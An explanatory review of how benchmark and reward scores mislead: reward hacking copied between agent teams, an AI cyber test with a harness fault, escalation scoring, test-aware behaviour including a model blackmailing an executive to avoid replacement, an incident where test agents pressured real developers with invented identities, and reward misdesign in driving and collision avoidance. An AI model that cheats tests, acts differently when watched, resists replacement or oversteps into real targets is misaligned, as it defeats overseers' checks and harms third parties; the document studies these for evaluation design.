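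The benchmark score also became harder to interpret. A model that solved, without cheating, every task any model had ever solved would score 78 percent. A higher score could mean that a model had solved new tasks or that it had stolen answers, and testers would have to read the transcripts to find out which.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

OpenAI's agents shared what they learned, so testing agents one at a time may not be enough. Vaid (2026) investigated this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular test inputs and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

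Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents that read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that didn't read it. The sentence accurately described the pass criterion, and knowing it led many agents to put the criterion above the rules.

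After each round, agents could read their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. A rejection seems to remove the permission to cheat that an "accepted" label gives, but agents can still learn how to cheat from the code.

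Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without. On one of the two problems, cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over four rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12 percent. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. How far cheating spreads evidently depends heavily on the problem, though two problems are too few to measure how much.

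A warning was less effective if it came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted. In that case, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the record didn't label the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

These rates may not be typical of all language models, because one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied 16,129 of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. The tasks also had no honest way to pass, so the experiments don't measure how often an agent would copy a cheat when it could solve the problem instead.

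### A pass from the wrong starting point

A harness fault can change what a pass means even when the agent does nothing wrong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. To pass, a model had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never passed.

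AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error gave them extra access and put them in "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

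The test therefore shows that both Astra models can take over such a network once they have a foothold, but not how often they could get one. If a model got the foothold in one attempt out of ten, its success rate for the whole attack would be about 10 percent, despite its perfect record from the easier start. The error affects the comparison between models less, since it was in the network and presumably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too.

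AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. That is better than just correcting the error, because an attacker who has stolen an employee's password also starts inside, and a defender would want to know both rates. Other conditions also limit the result. For example, the models' safeguards were off, and no security team was trying to stop them.

### Scoring a simulated crisis

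Some tests of language models have no correct answer that a model could get by cheating, and the difficulty is deciding what the score should mean. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries through two weeks of simulated diplomacy and conflict. Each day, the countries chose from a list of 27 actions. The researchers sorted these by severity and gave each class a weight: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for using nuclear weapons. All five models escalated to some degree, and in rare cases a model launched a nuclear attack.

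The weights are a judgement, and other reasonable weights can reverse the ranking. Take three invented models, each playing one game.

| What the model did | Weights from the 2024 study | Nuclear weight raised to 600 | Worst single act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 acts of posturing | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| 2 violent attacks | 56 | 56 | 28 |
| 1 nuclear strike, 10 acts of de-escalation | 40 | 580 | 60 |

Under the study's weights, the model that used a nuclear weapon scores as the most peaceful. Sixteen acts of posturing add more to the score than one nuclear strike, and thirty acts of de-escalation cancel a strike out. This did no harm in the study because the models weren't trying to lower the score and the researchers also reported which kinds of action the models took. If the same formula were used as a training reward, it would encourage such trade-offs, so it would be safer to count nuclear strikes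 separately, like interventions by a safety monitor.

Later studies have used different measures. In a benchmark of foreign-policy decisions, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models made only one recommendation per scenario, so the benchmark couldn't show how a crisis would develop over several moves.

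Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. A scoring rule that gave every nuclear strike the same weight would not distinguish between the two. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it knew the game would end at a fixed turn. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look far safer than it was with one.

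It is unclear how much this reveals about a real crisis. The countries in the 2024 study had names such as Purple and Orange, so a model could easily have recognised the scenario as an exercise.

### When a model recognises a test

A test score predicts behaviour in the field only if the system behaves the same way in the test and in the field. A simulated F-16 can't detect that it is being tested, but a language model may, from clues such as a made-up company name or a suspiciously convenient file. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its score describes only that behaviour, and more test runs would just measure it more precisely.

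Models are fairly good at recognizing when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from ordinary use. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows that models can often tell the difference when asked, but not that they act on it.

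The best-known figures on behaviour come from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues. In their invented scenario, a model learns that a company is about to replace it and has a chance to blackmail the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

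If those rates held generally and the model recognised 90 percent of tests, testers would see blackmail in about 11 percent of runs, but the rate in runs the model took to be real would be five times as high. However, the researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written and didn't assign its beliefs at random. Whatever made it call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely, so the effect of the belief itself could be much smaller. The scenario was also extreme. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, as saying that they had always presented the result as a stress test that didn't represent normal use.

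Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

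The prompt asked the models to imagine they were experts in a hacking contest. It limited which test systems they could attack, but didn't say how they could use the internet. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), said the agents had gone beyond the assignment without breaking an explicit prohibition. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent reasoned that the software site was "genuinely real" but still seems to have decided that its developers were part of the test. AISI says the evidence about what the agents believed is mixed.

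A clearer case of mistaken identity occurred at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that a fictional target had the same name as a real website. The testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The model treated the real site as part of the exercise and broke into it.

An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test makes the score too optimistic, while one that attacks a website because it thinks nothing is real could make the score too pessimistic. Testers can't correct the score without knowing which has happened, and the written reasoning that might show this is often missing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs its tests. These measures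 make a confused agent less likely to harm anyone, but they don't show what it would do if it knew the targets were real.

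## Can a scoring rule be checked on paper before any agent is run?

A scoring rule can be partly checked on paper. Anyone who has the formula can invent a few runs and work out which scores highest. Because no agent is involved, the check can't be skewed by one that behaves better when it suspects a test. These calculations would have exposed the patrol robot that shuttles between two checkpoints and the CARLA rule under which an agent could score higher by stopping early. They can't reveal a wall that somebody forgot to make solid, because that fault is in the simulator.

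### Eight checks and nineteen papers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues propose eight checks for training rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), and say the ideas also apply to performance metrics.

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver |
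| Preference order | Do people and the rule rank two runs the same way? | A drive that ends in a crash scores more than staying parked |
| Indifference point | At what risk do a gamble and a safe choice score the same? | A car may crash every 110 metres and still outscore a parked one |
| Learnable loophole | Does the rule pay for a bad habit that trained agents show? | A car circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly |
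| Missing attribute | Which outcomes does the rule leave out? | A rule that counts only progress allows violent braking |
| Redundant attribute | Does the rule count one outcome twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repair bills both cover the same dent |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the rule until one learner behaved well? | Weights that suit a short training run go into a much longer one |
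| Incomplete description | Can a reader find the full reward, what ends a run, the length of a time step and the discount on later rewards? | A paper prints the reward but not what ends a run |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The loophole check isn't strictly a paper exercise because it starts from the behaviour of trained agents, but a designer can ask the same question about behaviour nobody has seen yet.

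Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten closely and had to write to the researchers for details, because only one of the ten described its set-up thoroughly.

At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. Eight of those were among the ten, and none of the eight papers separated the shaping from the real goal or showed that it was harmless. One team, which trained a car for a racing game, admitted that the car took poor racing lines because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

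Eight teams described how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that this fits the reward to one learning method and one length of training. These adjustments may also explain why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the papers, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward's weights before publishing.

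The clearest failures came from an easy question, whether it is better to crash halfway to the destination or never to leave the parking space. The question could be answered for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score, although one of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gave one point per metre. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, it deducted 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car completely. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes halfway scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. Several of the nine comparisons rest on guesses about route length and speed, but no reasonable guess would close a gap as large as CARLA's.

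The same comparison can expose subtler faults. Suppose a rule awards points in proportion to the distance covered. A taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

### How large a crash penalty has to be

A real driver chooses between staying parked and setting off with some chance, but no certainty, of a crash. The indifference point is the crash probability at which the two options score the same.

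Suppose a car gets +10 for arriving, 0 for staying put and −100 for crashing. If it crashes with probability q, it averages 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q per trip. That is above zero when q is below 10/110, or about 9 percent, so a car that crashes on one trip in twelve still scores better by driving than by staying put. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway on average, the two choices score equally at one crash every 105 km, which is ten successful trips plus half of an eleventh.

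With S for the score of a successful trip, I for staying idle and A for an accident, the general formula is:

indifference point = (S − I) / (S − A)

A designer can also solve it backwards, starting from a tolerable risk q and finding the accident score that matches it:

A = S − (S − I) / q

| Tolerable crash risk per trip | Accident score needed if idling scores 0 | Accident score needed if idling scores −20 |
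|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | −100 | −320 |
| 1 in 100 | −990 | −2,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −99,990 | −299,990 |

The last column adds a penalty for standing still, which designers often include so that the car doesn't dawdle. A trip without an accident now scores 30 points more than staying put, so the accident score has to fall about three times as far to keep the accepted risk the same. Adding the idling penalty but leaving the accident score at −100 raises the accepted risk from 9 percent to 27 percent.

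This happened in one of the two rewards that had ranked the crash below the parked car, a reward for crossing junctions. It gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waited until time ran out scored −1. The reward's indifference point was a 16.5 percent chance of a collision per crossing, or one collision every 110 metres. If waiting had scored zero, the indifference point would have been about 7 percent.

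The other reward belonged to LeTS-Drive, a program for driving through crowds, and was the strictest of the nine. Its indifference point was about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

Designers still tend to rely on a penalty that looks big. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives collisions a large penalty so that avoiding them "dominates all other driving objectives". Whether avoiding collisions does dominate depends on the ratio in the formula. The same reward deducts points for unnecessary stops, which lowers the score for waiting and so raises the collision risk the agent will accept.

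People have to decide how much risk is tolerable, and the formula only converts that decision into points. Knox and colleagues suggest using money instead of points. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 and deaths are the only cost, a rule in dollars breaks even at one death per 1.16 million trips. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, but people outside the project can debate it more easily in this form.

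Very large penalties can prevent a program from learning to drive. A beginner crashes constantly, so if each crash loses it 99,990 points, its best score may come from never moving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a program that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, so that the final value reflects the real tolerance for crashes. Even a better reward doesn't guarantee a good driver. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), adding risk-related terms to the reward cut a simulated car's collision rate in fairly light traffic from 42.5 percent to 35.5 percent, which is still far above what anyone would accept on a road.

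### Two checks on the AlphaDogfight rule

AlphaDogfight's scoring fails the preference check. An instructor running a training flight would strongly prefer a kill from behind to a head-on kill that ends in a near-collision, but the contest counted each as one win.

The knockout matches were decided by who had more kills, so a win can be scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. An aircraft that avoids combat for the full 300 seconds gets a draw. The indifference point, where fighting and avoiding combat have the same expected score, is therefore a 1/2 chance of winning, and any fight with better than even odds is worth taking.

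Heron's program won 16 fights against Lockheed Martin's and lost 4, which comes to +12 on this scale. An air force flying crewed aircraft might tolerate a 1 percent chance of losing the aircraft. A loss would then have to score −99, and the same record would come to −380, far worse than twenty draws. If the aircraft were cheap drones and the tolerance were 20 percent, a loss would score −4 and the record would come to zero. The organisers could have seen before the contest that their rule accepted more risk than either of these alternatives.

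### Hints that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Shaping caused trouble in many of the driving papers, but there is a safe way to do it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add hints of one particular form without changing which behaviour is best:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before an action and s′ the situation after it. The potential, Φ, is any number the designer assigns to each situation, such as a higher number for being nearer the goal. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. The learner receives F in addition to its ordinary reward.

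Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the theorem with a bicycle. Each move scores −1 and reaching the goal scores 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal. Going forward now scores +2 and going back −1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining a point each round trip. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. If the bonus comes from a potential, a move back loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, and the round trip scores −2, as it did without the bonus.

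This gives a quick test for any shaping term. With no discount, the shaping rewards along any loop that returns to its starting state must add up to zero. Lockheed Martin's reward for being behind the opponent fails this test because the agent earned points for every moment it spent there. A potential-based reward would have given the agent points once, when it got behind the opponent, and taken them back when it lost the position.

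The theorem assumes a fixed environment with a finite number of situations. If future rewards are not discounted, every way of behaving must also eventually reach an end state, after which there is no more reward. Under these conditions, any addition to the reward that does not have this form can change the best behaviour in some environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the best behaviour.

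Test runs that stop need extra care, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains. Over a run of N steps, the hints in the middle cancel and leave:

shaped total = original total + γᴺ × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

Although the agent can't change where it starts, it can influence where it finishes. In Grześ's example, one finish has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With almost any usual discount, the agent earns more shaped reward at the finish with no reward of its own. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends, including when a timer stops it, fixes this. Otherwise, a patrol robot could raise its score by standing in a high-potential spot when its two hours run out.

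Even safe hints don't have to be in the score. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner makes the same updates if the designer uses the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of how good each situation is, instead of adding hints to the reward. Testers can then read the reward without separating the goal from the hints.

### When a stand-in can mislead

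Safe shaping preserves the best behaviour under the original reward, including when that reward measures the wrong thing. Designers rarely have the true goal as a formula, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call it hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

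proxy(π) < proxy(π′), but true(π) > true(π′)

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it may give two choices of rooms the same score when the owner values one more, but it never scores the worse choice higher. If it counts only the attic, it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values the two rooms more.

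The two-room proxy appears safe only if the robot can't act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 40 percent of days. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner would score the second higher, 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy that never reverses the true reward's order must either rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or give all behaviour the same score. This holds even if we consider only behaviour that scores close to the maximum. But for a fixed, finite list of behaviours, there is always some useful proxy that differs from the true reward and never reverses its order.

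Designers can reject a scoring rule on paper, but they can certify one only if the agent has few possible behaviours. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either what the agent can do or how hard it optimises, and should validate what it has learned before deploying it.

The definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing proxy as hackable because the proxy gives no points to a robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though no robot would learn to do that while being trained to wash dishes. The definition also doesn't account for how much the proxy and the true objective disagree. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so a hackable proxy often does no harm.

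Laidlaw and colleagues offered a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. They start with a reference policy, such as the system already in use, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if the behaviour that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to the buyer's question of whether the top scorer would be worse than the system it replaces.

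### A list of hazards

Most of the harm comes from a few kinds of disagreement, which a tester can look for directly. The tester lists every unsafe act and, for each act in each scenario, imagines two runs that differ only in that act. The unsafe run must score lower in every pair. This combines the checks for preference order and missing attributes. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar paired comparison when a trained agent seems to have found a loophole.

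The table applies this check to the patrol robot, which earns one point for each checkpoint it visits and loses five for each collision. It can't score the same checkpoint again until it has visited the other nine. In the second scenario, the robot has visited five checkpoints when a guard stops in the only doorway to the rest and stays there. Each cell gives the score without the unsafe act, then the score with it.

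| Unsafe act | Clear route | Guard in the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes into a guard | 30, then 25 | 5, then 25 |
| Speeds past people, cutting a lap to 30 minutes | 30, then 40 | 5, then 5 |
| Waits 40 minutes in front of the fire exit instead of beside it | 20, then 20 | 5, then 5 |

Only the first cell shows the result the owner would want. The collision penalty works on a clear route, but in the doorway the robot gains 20 points by shoving the guard aside. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same problem for a car behind an obstacle. If waiting loses enough points, the car scores higher by hitting the obstacle.

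A tester can sometimes cover every scenario with one inequality. If no run can earn more than 40 points, a collision penalty of 41 puts any run with a collision below zero, and the robot would score more by staying in its dock. But this covers only certain collisions. If a collision would end the run before the robot has earned anything, and a run without one earns 40 points, then setting out scores more on average than staying docked whenever the chance of a collision is below about 49 percent. The penalty therefore needs to pass one check for certain collisions and another for possible ones.

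The other two rows need new entries in the log before any penalty can apply. Omissions like these are common; Abouelazm and colleagues list nine driving papers whose rewards left out passenger comfort.

### Too many scenarios to check by hand

The hazard list is manageable for a robot with ten checkpoints. Twenty unsafe acts and fifty scenarios make a thousand pairs of runs, which is tedious but possible. Driving has unlimited scenarios, because the weather, the road and everyone else's movements can vary continuously. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in such a domain. They find no comprehensive method for validating rewards apart from Knox and colleagues' checks. They call for an automatic method and suggest building it from programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios.

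The objection holds for the search for loopholes, but it is much weaker against the simpler checks. Comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for a parked car takes a few minutes, and seven of nine published reward functions failed that check.

Some newer rewards have no formula to read. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes driving rewards that a model learns because the qualities they measure are hard to write as fixed rules. A tester can't inspect the terms of such a reward, but can still use it to score two runs and see which one scores higher.

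Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned that comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of runs, and a program checks how often the reward agrees. If there are no ties, the formula is:

coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

It runs from −1 to 1, and nobody has to train an agent or know the true reward.

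Their driving example gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on 10 percent of its trips averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. If the person ranks it below the parked car but agrees with the reward on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That looks high, although the one disagreement is over whether a car with a 10 percent chance of crashing should be on the road. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a tester should also read the list of disagreements.

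The coefficient seems to help designers. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents landed on the pad 63 percent of the time when trained on rewards from designers who saw the coefficient, and 20 percent when trained on rewards from those who didn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Setting the weights was hard work even with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 adjustments compared with 50 without it. The team therefore trained reward models to increase a smoothed version of the coefficient directly, and used them to teach agents different driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

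Other recent tools are meant to give a warning before training starts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) presents an audit for verifiers, the programs that grade a model's output and supply its reward. The audit flags dangerous verifiers before anyone trains a model against them. *SimHack* (2026) aims to predict when detectable reward hacking will begin, using records of language models trained on coding problems with known loopholes, such as tests that the model can overwrite.

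Once an agent is running, a program can instead monitor it for reward hacking. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, applied automatic detectors to 15,247 training episodes. About one in five of the alarms was false, and the detectors missed nearly one in five cases of reward hacking.

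## Can automated search find the loopholes in a scoring rule?

Automated search can find some of the loopholes, but most of the search tools that testers use look for something else. A scenario search tries different scenarios on a finished system until it fails. Engineers learn where the system is weak, but not whether the score makes sense. To audit the score, testers need a behaviour search, which keeps the scenarios and the scoring rule fixed and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. People can then check whether they would want that behaviour.

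| | Scenario search | Behaviour search |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The system under test | The scenarios and the draft score |
| What the search varies | Traffic, weather, sensor errors | What the system does |
| What it looks for | A failure | A high score |
| What people learn | Where the system breaks | What the score rewards |

Manual checks cover only the runs somebody thought to compare, and a behaviour search can find others. It helps to understand scenario search first, because it is better developed and one such search exploited its own score.

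### Looking for the likeliest near-collision

Adaptive stress testing searches scenarios for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

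The search works like this:

1. The simulator sets two aircraft on courses that come from a statistical model of US radar data.
2. Once per simulated second, the search picks a seed, a number that fixes the outcome of every chance event in the simulator. Here the chance events are the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed.
3. ACAS X responds. The simulated pilots obey its first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.
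4. The simulator reports how likely that second's events were, how close the aircraft are, and whether a near-collision has occurred.
5. After at most 50 steps, the search scores the run. It then starts again, returning more often to the opening moves that led to high scores.

The search does not use the internals of ACAS X, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied as a compiled program. It needs only the seeds, and engineers can replay any failure by entering the same seeds.

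The search's own score has two parts:

score = sum of log(probability of each step's events) + final term

The final term is a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near-collision. Otherwise it is minus the closest distance between the aircraft, which steers the search towards closer approaches until it finds a near-collision. The logarithms bias the search towards likelier failures. For example, one route to a near-collision might need two manoeuvres that each happen one time in ten, while another needs a single manoeuvre that happens one time in a thousand. The first route loses 4.6 points and the second 6.9, so the search settles on the first.

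Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb. The pilot then obeyed and climbed towards the other aircraft. They also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Some happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

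These rates don't measure how often airliners nearly collide, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then selected the pilots' worst plausible moves. Many of the failures required sudden, aggressive maneuvers that real pilots almost never make.

### What an alert costs

ACAS X also has a scoring rule, because its designers used an optimiser to choose which instruction it gives in each situation. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014) lists the following values, which may be illustrative.

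| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | −1 |
| Alert | −0.01 |
| Reversing an earlier instruction | −0.01 |
| Strengthening an instruction | −0.009 |
| Clear of conflict | +0.0001 |

With these values, the penalty for a near-collision is the same as for 100 alerts. If the system has only one chance to alert, and an alert would remove all the risk, alerting gives a lower expected penalty when the chance of a near-collision is above about 1 percent. If an alert would remove only half the risk, the threshold is about 2 percent. ACAS X's actual thresholds are more complicated because it can wait a second and reassess.

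Without a penalty for alerts, the highest-scoring strategy would be useless. A specialist told the Flight Safety Foundation that engineers could build a "perfectly safe system" that alerted pilots all the time. Pilots would soon ignore it. This had already happened in places with TCAS, the older system that ACAS X replaces. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, notes that TCAS alerts so often near parallel runways that pilots often inhibit its instructions during approach.

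According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, a note from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, system experts and operational users defined the optimiser's objectives. Tuning then involved changing the settings, generating new logic and simulating it to measure collisions and alerts. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) aimed to make the system safe, suitable for normal operations and acceptable to its users. Smith's thesis used a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the full simulator, to predict which settings were worth trying.

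Lee and colleagues cite FAA figures in which ACAS X, compared with TCAS, reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17 to 54 percent, depending on the set of encounters, and roughly halved the number of alerts.

Some of the failures that stress testing found result from those fewer alerts. Lee and colleagues ran both systems side by side and searched for runs in which a near-collision occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They found 28 such runs from 2,700 starting positions. Several happened because ACAS X alerted later than TCAS, or because one aircraft was climbing too fast for a late alert to help. The reverse search found 39 runs in which only TCAS failed. Several runs can come from one starting position, so it is fairer to compare the number of positions that led to these failures, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

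A designer who saw only the 28 failures might make ACAS X alert earlier, which would bring back many of the unnecessary alerts. Scenario search can show this trade-off, but people have to decide how many unnecessary alerts they would accept to prevent one near-collision.

### A safety rule with a margin

Falsification is another kind of scenario search. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time, and a program looks for a run that breaks it. For two aircraft in a 50-second encounter, with horizontal separation h and vertical separation v in feet, the rule could be:

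□[0,50] (h > 500 ∨ v > 100)

The box means "always", the brackets give the time range in seconds, and ∨ means "or". The rule therefore requires the aircraft to always be more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically.

A plain yes or no would give the search nothing to follow, so the program converts the rule into a margin. "Or" becomes the larger of two numbers, and "always" becomes the smallest value over time:

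margin = min over t of max(h(t) − 500, v(t) − 100)

A positive margin means the run obeyed the rule, and a negative one means it broke the rule. Here are three seconds from an invented encounter:

| Second | h | v | h − 500 | v − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 900 | 60 | 400 | −40 | 400 |
| 39 | 600 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 100 |
| 40 | 300 | 130 | −200 | 30 | 30 |

If these are the closest three seconds, the margin is 30 feet. The search changes the pilots' manoeuvres to make the margin smaller. If one aircraft is 40 feet closer in height to the other at second 40, the margin becomes −10 feet and the program has found a violation.

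The margin depends on a choice of units. A foot of height counts as much as a foot of horizontal distance, although the rule's height limit is one-fifth of its horizontal limit. If the engineers divide each difference by its limit, the margin is 0.2 at second 39 and 0.3 at second 40. The search then treats second 39 as the most dangerous moment and concentrates on it.

Still, the margin matches the rule more closely than the straight-line distance that Lee and colleagues used. An aircraft passing 110 feet directly above another and one passing 510 feet to the side at the same height are both 10 feet short of a near-collision. The margin is 10 feet in both cases, but a search guided by straight-line distance would favour the first because those aircraft are closer together.

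Lee and colleagues point out that falsification and adaptive stress testing also have different objectives. Falsification searches for the lowest margin, so it would rank a direct hit, which has the worst possible value here (−100), above a −10 violation, even if the hit required wild flying. Adaptive stress testing treats all near-collisions as equally bad and searches for the most likely one.

### Pedestrians who walk into cars

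Because these searches maximise a score, they can exploit its flaws. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It lost points for unlikely events, and at least 10,000 points if no collision occurred.

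In one run, the pedestrian almost stopped, then turned hard left into the car. The search lost 131 points for unlikely events, which was far better than losing 10,000. The car's designers learned nothing useful from the collision, because the pedestrian was to blame. In another scenario, the pedestrian started farther back and walked more or less straight ahead. The car hit them because it ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road. This run revealed a real fault, and the search lost only 38 points.

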